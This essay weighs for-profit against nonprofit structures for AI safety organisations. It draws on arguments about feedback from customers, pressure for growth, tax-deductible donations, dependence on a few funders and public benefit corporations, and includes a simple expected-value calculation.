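Supporters of for-profit safety work argue that customers give faster and more honest feedback than grantmakers do. *AI safety needs startups*, by the training organisation BlueDot, warns that a research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and other researchers of its ideas, without proving that anyone would use the results. A company finds out much sooner if nobody wants its product.

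Kat Woods, in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, argues that for-profits "massively distort your incentives". Customers usually want their own immediate problems solved, so a company can grow quickly while doing little for safety. She advises founders to try a nonprofit first and consider a company if the few large grantmakers turn them down. Dave Orr, a commenter, objects that even an excellent test achieves nothing if no AI developer adopts it.

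Each is right about different products. If a tool works only when developers use it, sales are good evidence that it meets that condition. They are much weaker evidence of the value of research into a danger that customers haven't encountered. An organisation can also get feedback from customers without having shareholders. Manifund is a nonprofit, but it mostly covers its costs with a 5 percent fee on donations, so it loses income if people stop finding it useful.

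Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* argues that nonprofits find it harder to grow because they can't sell shares. Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes AI research tools, both started as nonprofits and later created companies to expand. Manifund acknowledges that tax-deductible donations can give a nonprofit 59 percent more money, but it thinks an extra 10 percent chance of growing tenfold is worth more.

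The arithmetic supports this if a company ten times the size does ten times as much good. Its expected benefit is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9,

compared with 1.59 for the nonprofit. If growth pulls the company away from safety and it does only five times as much good, the expected benefit is 1.4 and the nonprofit is better. The company has to do about seven times as much good for the two to be equal.

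When a company pursues both profit and safety, the two goals may require different choices. Suppose a founder has 100 product ideas whose profitability is unrelated to how much they improve safety. The most profitable idea has only a 10 percent chance of being among the ten best for safety. That chance is higher if customers will pay for safety, but investors will still prefer the most profitable idea.

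*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues that financial pressure motivates companies more than ethics does. Its examples include Character.AI, which announced new safety features for its chatbots after families sued over teenagers' deaths. That is a good argument for holding AI companies liable, but it doesn't show that the people who develop safety measures should work for profit, because a nonprofit could sell Character.AI the same measures.

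The essay also argues that nonprofits depend on too few donors. The FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. Companies can lose their funding suddenly as well, as clean technology start-ups did when venture investors left. The rise in AI safety donations makes private investment less necessary than it was in 2022, provided grantmakers can distribute the donations quickly.

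Founders can reduce the pressure for profit by choosing their investors carefully. *What happened to impact markets* suggests that charitable founders set up companies and take investment from nonprofit funders. Founders can also form a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Manifund supports this structure but admits that the law does little to make such companies put the public benefit first.

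Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research worries that founders can easily justify each commercial decision as they make it, but end up committed to a path they wouldn't have chosen. A safety team might accept one contract to pay its researchers, then hire engineers to fulfil it, then need more contracts to pay the engineers. Funders should therefore check each year how much staff time still goes to the work they wanted to support.
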